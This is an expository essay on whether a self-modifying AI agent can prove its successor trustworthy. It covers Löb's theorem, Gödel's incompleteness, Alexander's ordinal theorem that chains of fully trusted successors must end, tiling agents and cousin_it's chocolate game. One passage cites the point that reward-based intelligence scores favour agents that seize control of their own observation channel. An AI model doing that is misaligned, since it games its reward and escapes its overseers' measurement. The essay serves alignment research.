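# Whether an agent gains capability by trusting and verifying a successor it creates

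## The hand-over and what would count as a gain

An agent here is a program that draws conclusions and acts on them. When an agent writes a replacement for itself, the replacement is its *successor* and the original agent is the *maker*. In the *hand-over*, the maker passes its knowledge and resources to the successor and stops acting. Interest in such successions goes back at least to 1965, when I. J. Good argued that machines able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". The question is whether a hand-over leaves the line of agents more capable than it would have been if the maker had carried on, and whether the line can then repeat the step.

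Suppose an agent A runs on a machine with 100 units of memory. A's program and stored knowledge fill 60 units, and the other 40 are working space. A writes a successor, B, that does the same work in 30 units. A proves something about B, copies its knowledge across, stops, and frees its 60 units. B now has 70 units of working space, compared with A's 40.

Most of the difficulty is in what "proves something about B" means. A might prove that B gives the same answers as A to every question of a certain kind, or only that B never writes outside its own part of memory. A might also try to prove something far more ambitious, that everything B will ever conclude is true. Memory is also limited during the hand-over. The two programs together take up 90 units, so A has to finish its checking in the remaining 10.

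Little would change if A instead rewrote its own program in place until it fitted into 30 units. In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander (2020) treats self-modification as a case of succession in which the modified agent replaces the original.

### Three meanings of "more capable"

Whether B is more capable than A depends on the measure, and the literature uses at least three.

One measure of capability is what an agent could conclude given unlimited time. Alexander counts an agent as knowing a fact if the agent would list that fact when told to spend eternity listing everything it knows. An earlier paper, *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019), describes the agent in an empty room, with no stimulus or reward, doing nothing but listing theorems. The idealised agent also has unlimited memory, so the 30 units that B saves do not affect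 this measure. Alexander's theorem that a maker ranks above any successor it fully trusts is based on this measure. A maker *fully trusts* a successor if it knows the successor's code and knows that whatever the successor concludes is true.

A second measure is what an agent can do within fixed time and memory, and the 30 units matter a good deal here. Alexander grants that a successor may know less than its maker, and so do worse on the first measure, but run faster and do better in real time.

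The third measure is what an agent achieves in the world. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed such a score, which averages the rewards an agent collects across every computable environment and gives simpler environments more weight. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, object that the score depends on what the agent observes and so favours agents that seize control of their own observation channel. They would rather rate an agent by what its surroundings contain after it has acted, such as the amount of diamond. Legg and Hutter's score also treats an agent as a rule that turns past observations into actions, so two agents that always choose the same actions score the same, however much memory each one takes up. B's smaller size would affect its score only once B used the space it saved to act differently.

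These measures can diverge in either direction. If A's work consists of waiting for a slow chemical reaction, B may calculate twice as fast and get no more done. Any claim of a gain therefore has to specify the measure.

### The right comparison

The *net capability gain* is what the successor can do with the resources it receives, minus what its maker, A, could have done with the same resources and time if it had kept running its existing program. Those resources and time include what A spent on building and checking the successor.

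Suppose A has 1,000 hours and would spend 100 of them writing and checking B. Without the hand-over, A has 40 units of working space for 1,000 hours. With it, B has 70 units for 900 hours. If the job needs 50 units at once, B can do it and A cannot, however long it works (short of some slow workaround), so the hand-over is a gain. If the job is a long series of calculations that need 10 units each and have to run one after another, the extra space is useless. B runs no faster than A, so the hand-over reduces output by a tenth.

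If the same calculations can run side by side and the machine has enough processors, A runs four at a time and B runs seven. Over 1,000 hours, A would complete 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 calculation-hours. B would have 900 hours left after building and checking, and would complete 7 × 900 = 6,300. Building and checking could take up to about 428 hours before the advantage disappeared, since 7 × (1,000 − 428) is just over 4,000. Whether a hand-over produces a gain can therefore depend as much on how long the check takes as on how good the successor is.

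Two other baselines are wrong. Comparing B at the end with A at the moment of hand-over credits B with everything A would have learned in the meantime. Comparing B on a new machine with 200 units to A on the old one measures the effect of the new machine. If capability means what an agent could ever conclude, the arithmetic above no longer matters, because 100 hours make no difference when time is unlimited. We then have to compare only the list of conclusions A could reach with the list B could reach, which takes some logic.

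### Theories, soundness and consistency

A *formal theory* is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. A computer must be able to decide whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules. It can then check any proposed proof, and it can list every theorem by working through all possible proofs in order. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers and for mathematical induction. It has infinitely many axioms because every formula has its own instance of induction, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out that recognising an instance is a mechanical task.

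An idealised agent that reasons only by proof can conclude exactly the theorems of some formal theory. A *weaker* successor can prove fewer things than its maker, however long both run, while a *smaller* successor has a shorter program or needs less memory. The program that lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic is short. Attaching a million-line table of sums would make it much larger without adding any theorems, so deleting the table would make it smaller but no weaker. Dropping multiplication from the theory gives Presburger arithmetic, which is complete (it settles every statement in its own language) but much weaker, yet the program that lists its theorems is hardly any shorter. We therefore can't tell from the 30 units that B saves whether B is weaker than A.

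A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Consistency is a minimum requirement, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement. A theory is *sound* if all its theorems are true. Soundness implies consistency, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can still prove false statements.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Peano arithmetic, for example, can express the claim "no proof from these axioms ends in 0 = 1" as a claim about numbers, because numbers can encode formulas and proofs. Standard set theory proves this claim, but Peano arithmetic, if consistent, does not.

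Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G for which Peano arithmetic proves that G holds exactly if Peano arithmetic has no proof of G. If there were a proof of G, Peano arithmetic could prove that this proof exists, and by the equivalence it would also prove the negation of G, which would make it inconsistent. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it has no proof of G. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then G". If Peano arithmetic also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, so it cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

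Adding the consistency of Peano arithmetic as a new axiom gives a stronger theory, which proves Peano arithmetic consistent but cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the opposite axiom, that Peano arithmetic is *in*consistent, gives a theory that is consistent but unsound, because the new axiom is false. An agent that reasoned in that theory would hold a false belief that no check for contradictions could detect.

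Suppose A and B both reason in Peano arithmetic, and A wants to prove that everything B concludes is true. Such a proof would show that B never concludes 0 = 1. A knows from B's code that B's conclusions are the theorems of Peano arithmetic, so A would have proved in Peano arithmetic that Peano arithmetic is consistent. A can do that only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, in which case the proof is worthless.

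Gödel's theorem limits only what can be proved inside the theory in question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other means can provide a conclusive argument for the consistency of many theories. A programmer who accepts set theory can vouch for both agents. A can still prove many other things about B, including that the two programs give identical answers.

### The Vingean principle

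The other obstacle is the difficulty of predicting an agent smarter than oneself, called Vingean uncertainty after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. When Vinge wanted to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, the editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia largely about AI alignment, quotes the exchange and gives Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, as an example. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not do this, but they knew it would try to win, and they could predict the outcome of a game with more confidence than the next move.

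The same entry uses a thought experiment to show that these are different kinds of knowledge. A person writes down, for each position, the probability of every move Deep Blue might make. A second player, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The person's predictions for each move are the same for both players, but they should expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue. A surprising move by Deep Blue is probably a strong one whose purpose the person missed, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The person believes Deep Blue will win because they know how it chooses its moves, and that belief is not contained in the table of probabilities.

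Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff turned this into a requirement on theories of self-modifying agents in 2013. The *Vingean principle* is that an agent which could predict a smarter successor's every action would already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason about the successor in general terms. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives nearly this wording. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) conclude that a maker's trust must rest on abstract properties of the successor. A should therefore aim for a theorem of the form "whatever action B takes, B will first have found a proof that the action is safe". If B is any smarter than A, A cannot prove a theorem of the form "at step 4,000 B will open this file". Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* likewise says that the maker must decide whether to approve a successor's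 design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, think or do.

The principle has exceptions. In a very simple, closed domain such as noughts and crosses, the best play may already be known, and a more intelligent player cannot improve on it. A reader's comment under the Arbital entry raises a more interesting difficulty. Anybody with Deep Blue's code could work out its exact moves on paper, so it is unclear in what sense the moves are unpredictable. The reader suggests that the principle needs a time limit, which seems right, because a person working on paper would not finish before the game was over.

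This makes the Vingean principle a claim about what agents can do within fixed time and memory, whereas Alexander's theorem is about what they could ever conclude. The two are compatible. Alexander remarks that a successor may be so much faster than its maker that the maker cannot feasibly simulate it, even with its code. A might then be able to derive everything B will ever conclude, given unlimited time, yet be unable to predict what B will do in the next minute.

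Together, the two obstacles seem to prevent A from fully checking any successor that would add to what A can do. If B only reproduces A's answers in less space, A may well be able to prove that it does, but B will never reach a conclusion that A could not have reached. If B reasons from an axiom that A lacks, or searches in ways that A has no time to follow, it may reach conclusions that A never would, but A has no proof that they are true or that B will use them well. Checks other than proof are limited too. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in full generality, no check that always finishes can both accept every change that is an improvement and reject every change that is not.

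## Why a fully trusted successor knows less than its maker

If a maker A and its successor B both reason in Peano arithmetic, A cannot prove that everything B concludes is true. A can prove this only if its theory proves more than B's, and even then it may not be able to.

### The reflection argument

Suppose A reasons in a formal theory T and B in a formal theory S. Both include basic arithmetic, and T can express everything S can. Full trust then means that T proves, for every sentence φ of S, the statement "if S proves φ, then φ". Logicians call this family of statements the *reflection principle* for S. It needs a separate statement for each φ because a theory cannot define truth for its own language. No single sentence in that language can therefore express the soundness of the whole theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

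T proves every theorem of S. If φ is a theorem of S, its proof is a finite string of symbols, and T has enough arithmetic to check it, so T proves "S proves φ". From this and the reflection statement for φ, T proves φ.

Now let φ be "0 = 1". T proves "if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". T also proves that 0 is not 1, so T proves that S never proves 0 = 1, and therefore that S is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, S cannot prove its own consistency unless S is inconsistent. If S were inconsistent, T would be too, since T proves everything S proves. So if A's theory T is consistent, A can prove everything B can, and can also prove that S is consistent, which B can't.

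Much less trust is enough for the maker to know more than its successor. Suppose T proves the reflection statements only for sentences which claim that every number passes some mechanical test, such as Fermat's last theorem. "0 = 1" counts as a trivial case, so T still proves S consistent. Conversely, notes on Gödel's theorems from the website Logic Matters show that if we add the consistency of an ordinary theory to that theory as an axiom, all the original theory's reflection statements of this restricted kind follow. Trusting B about such claims therefore amounts to believing that B's theory is consistent.

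For example, A might reason in standard set theory and B in Peano arithmetic. A can construct the set of whole numbers and define truth for sentences about them. A then checks that each axiom of Peano arithmetic is true and that each rule of inference preserves truth. A has then proved that every theorem B will ever prove is true.

A can prove some ordinary mathematics that B cannot, as well as the consistency of Peano arithmetic. One example concerns sequences that start with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1. The second writes the result in powers of 3, replaces every 3 with a 4, and subtracts 1 again, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps growing for a very long time. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that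 every such sequence eventually reaches 0. *Accessible Independence Results for Peano Arithmetic* (Kirby and Paris, 1982) showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this, and put the number of steps for the sequence starting from 4 at around 10^121,210,700.

A can prove Goodstein's theorem, which says that the Goodstein sequence for every starting number reaches 0. B cannot prove the theorem, but given enough time it can confirm it for any particular starting number by calculating the sequence until it reaches 0. It is hard to think of a practical job for B in which this limitation would matter.

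### Ordinals as programs

Alexander reaches a similar conclusion in a different way, by comparing the *ordinals* that the two agents can name. Ordinals extend counting past the finite numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, the first infinite ordinal, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Alexander introduces them through programs that print other programs.

| Program | What it prints | Its ordinal |
|---|---|---|
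| "End" | Nothing | 0 |
| "Print('End')" | The program for 0 | 1 |
| "Print('Print('End')')" | The program for 1 | 2 |
| A loop that starts with "End" and keeps wrapping it in another "Print" | The programs for 0, 1, 2, … | ω |
| A program that prints this loop | The program for ω | ω + 1 |
| The same loop, but starting from the program for ω | Programs for ω, ω + 1, ω + 2, … | ω·2 |
| A loop that writes loops of this kind | Programs for ω, ω·2, ω·3, … | ω² |

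A program is a *notation* if everything it prints is a notation. "End" is a notation because it prints nothing. Alexander takes the smallest set of programs that satisfies this rule, which excludes circular cases such as a program that prints only itself. The ordinal of a notation is the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinals of all the programs it prints. A *computable ordinal* is one that has a notation.

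Whenever a pattern appears in the list, someone can write a program that runs through the whole pattern and gives an ordinal beyond it. Continuing this way from ω² leads to ω³, then ω^ω, and eventually ε₀, the smallest ordinal x for which ω^x = x. Computable ordinals continue far beyond ε₀. No program can print all the notations and nothing else, because that program would itself be a notation. It would then have to print itself, which would make its ordinal greater than itself.

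Alexander defines an agent's intelligence, here called its *score*, as the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinal of every program that the agent knows to be a notation. An agent that recognised the programs for all the finite numbers, but none for larger ordinals, would score ω. Alexander points out that the definition resembles the way logicians measure the strength of theories. The usual value for Peano arithmetic on that measure is ε₀.

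Alexander imagines a master agent that spends eternity designing better and better sub-agents, each less intelligent than itself. If intelligence scores were whole numbers, and each sub-agent scored at least one point more than the last, the sub-agents would eventually overtake any master. Ordinals avoid this problem because a master can score ω, which is larger than every whole number, while its sub-agents score 1, 2, 3 and so on forever without reaching it.

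### Alexander's theorem

Alexander calls full trust *total endorsement*. The theorem is that if A totally endorses B, then A has a higher score than B, provided that both agents are truthful and A knows the rule that a program is a notation if everything it prints is a notation.

1. A takes B's code and pastes it into a template. The result is a program, p, that would run B under instructions to spend eternity listing notations, and would print whatever B listed.
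2. Since A knows B's code, A knows that p prints exactly those programs that B knows to be notations.
3. Since A knows that B is truthful, A knows that all of these programs really are notations.
4. By the rule, p is then a notation too, and A knows that it is.
5. The ordinal of p is the smallest one greater than the ordinals of all the programs that B knows to be notations. That is the definition of B's score. So A knows a notation for B's score, and since A's score exceeds every ordinal for which A knows a notation, it exceeds B's.

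For instance, if B recognises only the programs for finite numbers, then p has the ordinal ω, which is also B's score. A recognises p, so A scores at least ω + 1.

The formal version of the proof uses a language without symbols for addition or multiplication, so it does not depend on Gödel's self-referential sentences. It also uses only a small part of total endorsement. A has to know that B is truthful about notations, but the five steps still work if A doubts B's other beliefs. A also does not need to know that A itself is truthful.

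As Alexander notes, having a higher score does not by itself mean that A knows everything B knows. If A can also confirm individual items on B's list, the reflection argument shows that B's knowledge is part of A's. Alexander's argument places the difference between A and B on a scale, which matters when B writes its own successor.

Alexander argues that A cannot avoid the theorem by choosing its successor at random. Suppose A uses random numbers to pick one of k possible successors and does not know which one it has picked. If A knows the result is truthful, it must know that all k candidates are truthful, since otherwise it could not rule out having picked an untruthful one. The theorem then applies to each candidate, so A outscores them all. A could still draw a successor that outscores it if it included candidates it did not know to be truthful.

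### Why the line must end

If B fully trusts a successor C, and C fully trusts a successor D, their scores go down at each step. A decreasing sequence of ordinals always ends after finitely many steps, though the number of steps may not be fixed in advance. From ω, the first step goes down to a finite number, say a million, which leaves at most a million more steps. From ω·2, the sequence may first drop to ω + 500 and then take 500 steps to reach ω, but the next step again goes down to a finite number.

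Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the reflection principle for T₀, let T₂ be T₁ plus the reflection principle for T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀ can fully trust a successor that reasons in T₉, which can fully trust one that reasons in T₈. After ten hand-overs, the line of successors reaches Peano arithmetic, and any further successor would need an even weaker theory. Let T_ω be the union of all these theories. An agent that reasons in T_ω can choose a successor that reasons in T₁₀ or T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, but it has to choose some particular Tₙ, and the line then reaches Peano arithmetic after n more of these hand-overs.

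Alexander calls the result a Knight-Darwin Law for artificial agents, after Charles Darwin and Andrew Knight's principle that no line of organisms can fertilise itself forever. Under this law, no infinite sequence of truthful agents can exist in which each agent creates the next, knows its code and knows that it is truthful. The law does not involve scores, so it should interest readers who reject the score as a measure of intelligence. It does not cover agents with several makers, who might each know only part of the code.

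The theorem rules out only a line of fully trusted successors that never ends, so the line can have any finite length, even a trillion generations. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2013) reports a result that shows such lines exist. For any ordering of the whole numbers that a program can list and that has no infinite descent, there are machines, one for each number, that all know one another's exact code. Each machine also knows that every machine below it in the ordering is truthful.

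Goodstein's sequences show how little a guarantee of finiteness may tell us. The proof that they reach 0 replaces the base with ω at every step. The sequence 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 then becomes:

- ω^ω
- ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2
- ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1
- ω²·2 + ω·2
- ω²·2 + ω + 5

The numbers grow while the ordinals fall, and since the ordinals cannot fall forever, the sequence has to reach 0.

Kirby and Paris describe a game with the same property. A hydra is a tree whose outermost branches are its heads. At stage n, Hercules cuts off a head. The hydra then grows n new copies of the damaged part of the tree, starting from one segment further down towards the root. If the head was attached directly to the root, nothing grows back. The hydra can become enormous, yet Hercules wins whatever order he cuts in, because every cut lowers an ordinal that one can assign to the tree. (Peano arithmetic cannot prove that every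 computable strategy wins.)

Alexander compares a line of successors to the hydra. Each new agent may be faster and better at solving problems than the last, but there is less that it could ever know. The comparison is good, but it also counts against any practical conclusion, because a process that must stop but may first take 10^121,210,700 steps never stops in practice.

### How much trust it takes

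Whether the line of successors has to end also depends on what each maker proves about the next. Logicians have known for decades of infinite chains of consistent theories in which each theory proves the next one consistent. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh, 2021) surveys what happens under stronger kinds of trust.

| What each theory proves about the next one | Can the chain go on forever? |
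|---|---|
| It is consistent | Yes |
| It is right whenever it proves that a program halts | Yes |
| It is right whenever it proves a claim such as "this program eventually stops printing" | Not if a program can list the chain |
| It is right whenever it proves that an ordering has no infinite descent | No |

The last three properties are called Σ₁-soundness, Σ₂-soundness and Π¹₁-soundness. Each covers every claim of the same logical form as the example. The results assume that the theories contain a certain amount of mathematics. It is partly an open question whether a chain too complicated for a program to list could satisfy the third row.

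Alexander's agents belong in the last row because they know facts about notations, and calling a program a notation amounts to saying that there is no infinite descent through its outputs. Alexander mentions the infinite chains in a footnote and replies that they exist only for weaker languages. But the third row may be more relevant to machines. If each agent is a program that writes the next without outside input, we can list the whole line by running the first agent, then running the successor it writes, and so on. Full trust covers claims such as "this program eventually stops printing", so such a line must end even if the agents know nothing about ordinals.

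A maker that proves only that its successor is consistent can belong to an infinite chain of makers and successors. However, by a theorem of Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay, Peano arithmetic cannot prove of any such chain that every member proves the next one consistent. An agent that reasoned in Peano arithmetic therefore could not prove that the chain would continue forever. Walsh also notes that all the known examples of infinite chains use artificial theories, which logicians built for the purpose with self-reference and similar tricks.

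The last row comes from *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018). They rank theories by how far down a chain of this kind can go, and show that for sufficiently strong theories the rank equals the ordinal that logicians already used to measure strength. This is probably the best defence of Alexander's use of ordinals, because it means that ordinals of this kind measure how far a chain of trusted successors can go down from a theory, whether or not they also measure intelligence.

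### Why A cannot simply copy itself

An exact copy of A would know exactly what A knows, but it is not a counterexample because A cannot know that the copy is truthful. A can print its own code, so if it knew that the copy was truthful, it would also know that A was truthful. William Reinhardt proved in the 1980s that an ideal agent cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness.

*A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander, 2011) gives a short proof that no truthful agent can know both its own program and the fact that everything it knows is true. Let e be an agent A's program, which lists everything A knows. Gödel's method produces a sentence φ that is true exactly when e never lists φ. Suppose A knows that e is its own program and that everything it knows is true. A can then reason that if φ were false, e would list φ, so A would know φ, and φ would be true. This is a contradiction,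 so φ must be true. But A has now derived φ, so A knows φ and e lists it. That makes φ false, which contradicts the assumption that everything A knows is true.

The ordinal theorem gives the same answer more quickly. A cannot totally endorse itself, because its score would then have to be higher than its own score.

A truthful machine can know that it is truthful without knowing which program it is, and vice versa. Reinhardt conjectured that a truthful machine could know that it was truthful and that it had *some* program, without knowing which one. Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000, using difficult results about ordinals. Alexander (2013) generalises the idea in *Fast-collapsing theories*, showing that if a truthful agent's knowledge is "generic" in a certain technical sense, we can teach the agent that it is truthful and it will remain truthful. Alexander also constructs a truthful machine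 that knows exactly which program it is but does not know that it is truthful.

Neither machine can hand over to a copy of itself that it fully trusts. Carlson's machine could read a file containing its own program without knowing that the program was its own. Alexander's machine would recognise the program but would not know whether to believe what the copy said.

Walsh (2021), in *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis*, proves without self-reference that a sufficiently strong and sound theory cannot prove its own Π¹₁-soundness. This is good evidence that these results do not depend on a trick with self-reference. The idea is close to Alexander's. The proof takes all the orderings that the theory can prove to have no infinite descent and constructs a new ordering that is just too long to be one of them. If the theory could prove its own soundness, it could also prove that this new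 ordering has no infinite descent, which is impossible by construction.

*A classification of incompleteness statements* (2024) shows that strong, sound theories can prove their own soundness for some combinations of the kind of soundness and the way the theory is defined. These examples rely on nonstandard definitions of the theories. They don't help A, because a program can list A's theory and Walsh's theorem covers all such theories.

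### Testing the premises

Unlike real agents, the agents in these theorems know every logical consequence of what they know. As Alexander says, an otherwise well-behaved agent might state P and "if P then Q" but never state Q. I doubt this is a serious problem for the proof itself, because A has to make only a handful of deductions, and a real agent could follow all five steps in a few minutes.

The assumption of unlimited time matters more. To apply the theorem to real systems, Alexander imagines putting them in the empty room too and ordering them to state the facts they know in a fixed language. Some would disobey, perhaps by saying "1 = 0" out of spite or by saying nothing, and the theorem has little bearing on them. Even if A and B both obey, A's higher score is compatible with B producing more theorems than A in the next year or the next billion years, because the score sets no time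 limit.

Alexander points out that the proof works even if B is far too complex for A to simulate, because the proof never runs B. A only pastes B's code into a larger program and reasons about the result, much as a programmer in a functional language such as Haskell can combine functions without executing them. But A gains little from the theorem, because although the resulting program names a larger ordinal than any B can name, A will never see it finish.

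Alexander links the ability to name ordinals to intelligence, arguing that each advance to a really new kind of ordinal takes pattern-matching, creativity and the ability to generalise. He compares the ordinals to a ladder. On a good ladder, every agent has some rung it cannot reach, and the ordinals have this property because no program can list all the notations for them. Bill Hibbard's earlier measure, which uses whole numbers, lacks it, since some agents can climb the whole way. Alexander does not claim that his measure is the only true one. He accepts that an agent may be good at solving problems and poor at ordinals, and suggests that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for what he measures.

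Even as a measure of mathematical knowledge, the score misses a lot. A program could print the notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on while searching for a contradiction in set theory, and print something that isn't a notation if it ever finds one. If set theory is consistent, this program is a notation for ω. An agent can know this only by knowing that set theory is consistent, which is a great deal to know, yet it scores no higher than it would for the simple loop in the table. More generally, Walsh points out that what it takes to recognise an ordinal depends on how it is written down. Walsh adds that the standard ordinal of a theory stays the same when we add certain true statements as axioms, including every truth of arithmetic. If Alexander's score behaves the same way, two agents could have equal scores although one knew far more about numbers.

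This weakens the claim that B is less *intelligent* than A, but it does not affect the reflection argument or the theorem that a line of fully trusted successors must end, because neither involves the score.

Alexander assumes that an agent that writes a successor without help knows the successor's code, which seems reasonable, at least at the moment of creation. It is much less clear that A would know that B is truthful. Alexander argues that an agent that wants an intelligent successor should design one that believes no mathematical falsehoods, but A may do this without being able to prove that it has. Suppose A reasons in Peano arithmetic and writes B as a program that lists the theorems of set theory. This is easy to write because the axioms fit on a single page. If set theory is sound, then B is truthful and can prove everything A can and much more, including Goodstein's theorem. A knows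 B's code and lacks only a proof that B's theorems are true.

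## Successors as strong as their maker

Instead of a stronger successor, A could aim more modestly for one exactly as strong as itself, so that no strength is lost from one successor to the next. A still cannot prove that everything such a successor concludes is true, but it may not need to. If B's job is to run a warehouse, A needs to know only that B will act safely, which B could do even if it were wrong about hydras.

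Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this version of the problem in their 2013 draft *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A design for an agent *tiles* if agents of that design approve successors of the same design, so the design can repeat like tiles across a floor. The agents in the draft act only after proving that the action meets some standard, which we can call safety. The simplest agents of this kind do not tile because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, and this problem is called the *Löbian obstacle*.

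### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory with enough arithmetic to express and prove facts about its own proofs. The statement "if T proves φ, then φ" means that a proof of φ in T can be trusted. Löb's theorem says that T proves this statement only if it also proves φ. Gödel's second theorem is the case where φ is "0 = 1". If T proved its own consistency, it would prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and therefore, by Löb's theorem, 0 = 1.

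The proof uses a sentence L, constructed by Gödel's method, which T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ".

1. Suppose T proves L. T can check that proof, so T also proves "T proves L". Together with L, this gives φ, so T proves φ.
2. Step 1 is simple enough for T to carry out itself, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
3. By assumption, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Combined with step 2, this means that T proves "if T proves L, then φ".
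4. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. T can check this proof too, so T proves "T proves L", and step 3 then gives φ.

One way to avoid the theorem is to block a step in its proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) takes this approach to logics of knowledge, which usually have an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. An agent that knows this axiom and can carry out the steps above ends up "knowing" every statement, including the false ones. Making the agent unable to construct L would prevent this, but ordinary arithmetic is enough to construct L, so the agent would have to give up a good deal of arithmetic even though the aim was to lose nothing.

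### How the theorem blocks a hand-over

Suppose A and B both reason in T, and each takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. A can prove from B's code that "if B takes an action, then T proves that the action is safe". To conclude that the action *is* safe, A also needs "if T proves that the action is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, A can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe.

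B could wipe the warehouse's records, which A can prove is unsafe. To approve B, A would have to show that T contains no proof that wiping the records is safe. Showing this would also show that T is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, but T cannot prove its own consistency. A therefore cannot approve B, even though B follows the same rule as A.

If A instead went through every action B might ever take and either proved it safe or removed it from B's options, A would be doing B's thinking in advance. Under the Vingean principle, this is impossible if B is any smarter than A.

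A can approve B if A can prove B's theory sound. But that theory has to be weaker than A's, and a line of successors eventually runs out of weaker theories, as the one that started at T₁₀ did. A weaker theory also lets an agent approve fewer plans. A maker that reasons in set theory could approve a plan that relied on Hercules beating every hydra, whatever strategy he used, while a successor that reasons in Peano arithmetic could approve only plans with a fixed limit on the hydra's height.

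### The chocolate game

In *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017), the forum user cousin_it reduces the problem to a game. A program must decide either whether to take a chocolate or whether to accept another program, whose source code it sees, as its successor. A program wins if it takes the chocolate, every successor it would accept takes the chocolate, every successor those successors would accept does too, and so on. For simplicity, programs can consult an oracle that determines whether Peano arithmetic proves a given statement.

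In the table, X is a program that always takes the chocolate, and Y is its candidate successor. The results assume that Peano arithmetic is sound.

| X accepts Y if … | Does X win? | Does X accept itself? |
|---|---|---|
| (never) | Yes | No |
| Y is an exact copy of X | Yes | Yes |
| Peano arithmetic proves that Y wins | Yes | No |
| Peano arithmetic proves "if X wins, then Y wins" | No | Yes |
| Peano arithmetic proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X | Yes | Yes |
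| Peano arithmetic proves that Y takes the chocolate and accepts only programs that X accepts | Yes | Yes |

Accepting only exact copies lets the line continue, but X would reject a copy with one renamed variable, so the line can never improve.

The natural rule is for X to accept exactly those programs that Peano arithmetic proves to be winners. X wins with this rule, because every program it accepts really is a winner. But X does not accept itself. Let R be a program that refuses the chocolate. If Peano arithmetic proved that X wins, it would also prove that X rejects R, and therefore that "R wins" has no proof. Peano arithmetic would then again have proved its own consistency.

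The rule in the fourth row borrows an idea from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When the players are programs that can read each other's code, Löb's theorem can help them cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) discusses DupocBot, a program that searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When DupocBot plays a copy of itself, both copies will cooperate if there is a short enough proof that DupocBot cooperates, because both will find it. Given this, Andrew Critch's version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that such a proof exists if the maximum length is large enough.

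The same idea fails in the chocolate game. X accepts itself, since "if X wins, then X wins" is trivially true, but it also accepts R.

1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves that X accepts R. Then it also proves that X loses, because R refuses the chocolate.
2. So it proves "if X wins, then R wins", since a conditional whose first half is false counts as true.
3. By X's rule, X then accepts R.
4. Peano arithmetic can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if there is a proof that X accepts R, then X accepts R".
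5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves that X accepts R, and by steps 1 to 3, X does accept R.

According to cousin_it, X accepts every other loser too.

The rule in the fifth row solves this by counting steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses the chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses the chocolate, and so on. Counting steps of computation instead would not work, because a program that ran X to the end and then refused the chocolate would pass. X still accepts itself and every provable winner. It rejects R, because R loses in one step and X does not. The naive rule failed because its condition, that X wins, could be false, and then any Y would pass. The new rule's comparison starts from the fact that X takes the chocolate, which is true whichever programs X accepts.

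The proof that X wins is by induction. X cannot lose in one step. If Peano arithmetic is sound, no program that X accepts can lose in one step either, so X cannot lose in two. Then no program that X accepts can lose in two steps, so X cannot lose in three, and so on. The argument relies on the soundness of Peano arithmetic at every stage, so X cannot carry it out using Peano arithmetic alone.

Under this rule, the line can go on forever with every member reasoning in Peano arithmetic, but it cannot move up to a stronger theory. Suppose Y follows the same rule but looks for its proofs in set theory, and suppose Peano arithmetic proved that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. Set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is sound, so the induction showing that X never loses can be carried out in set theory. Because set theory also proves everything that Peano arithmetic proves, it would then prove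 that Y never loses, and in particular that Y never accepts R. But Y would accept R if set theory were inconsistent, so set theory would have proved its own consistency. That is impossible if set theory is consistent, so in that case X rejects Y. X could still gain in a different way, by accepting a faster or smaller program that reasons in Peano arithmetic.

Wei Dai suggested the rule in the last row, and cousin_it found a program that the step-counting rule accepts and Dai's rule rejects. Under Dai's rule, the line cannot move up, because no successor may accept a program that its maker would have rejected.

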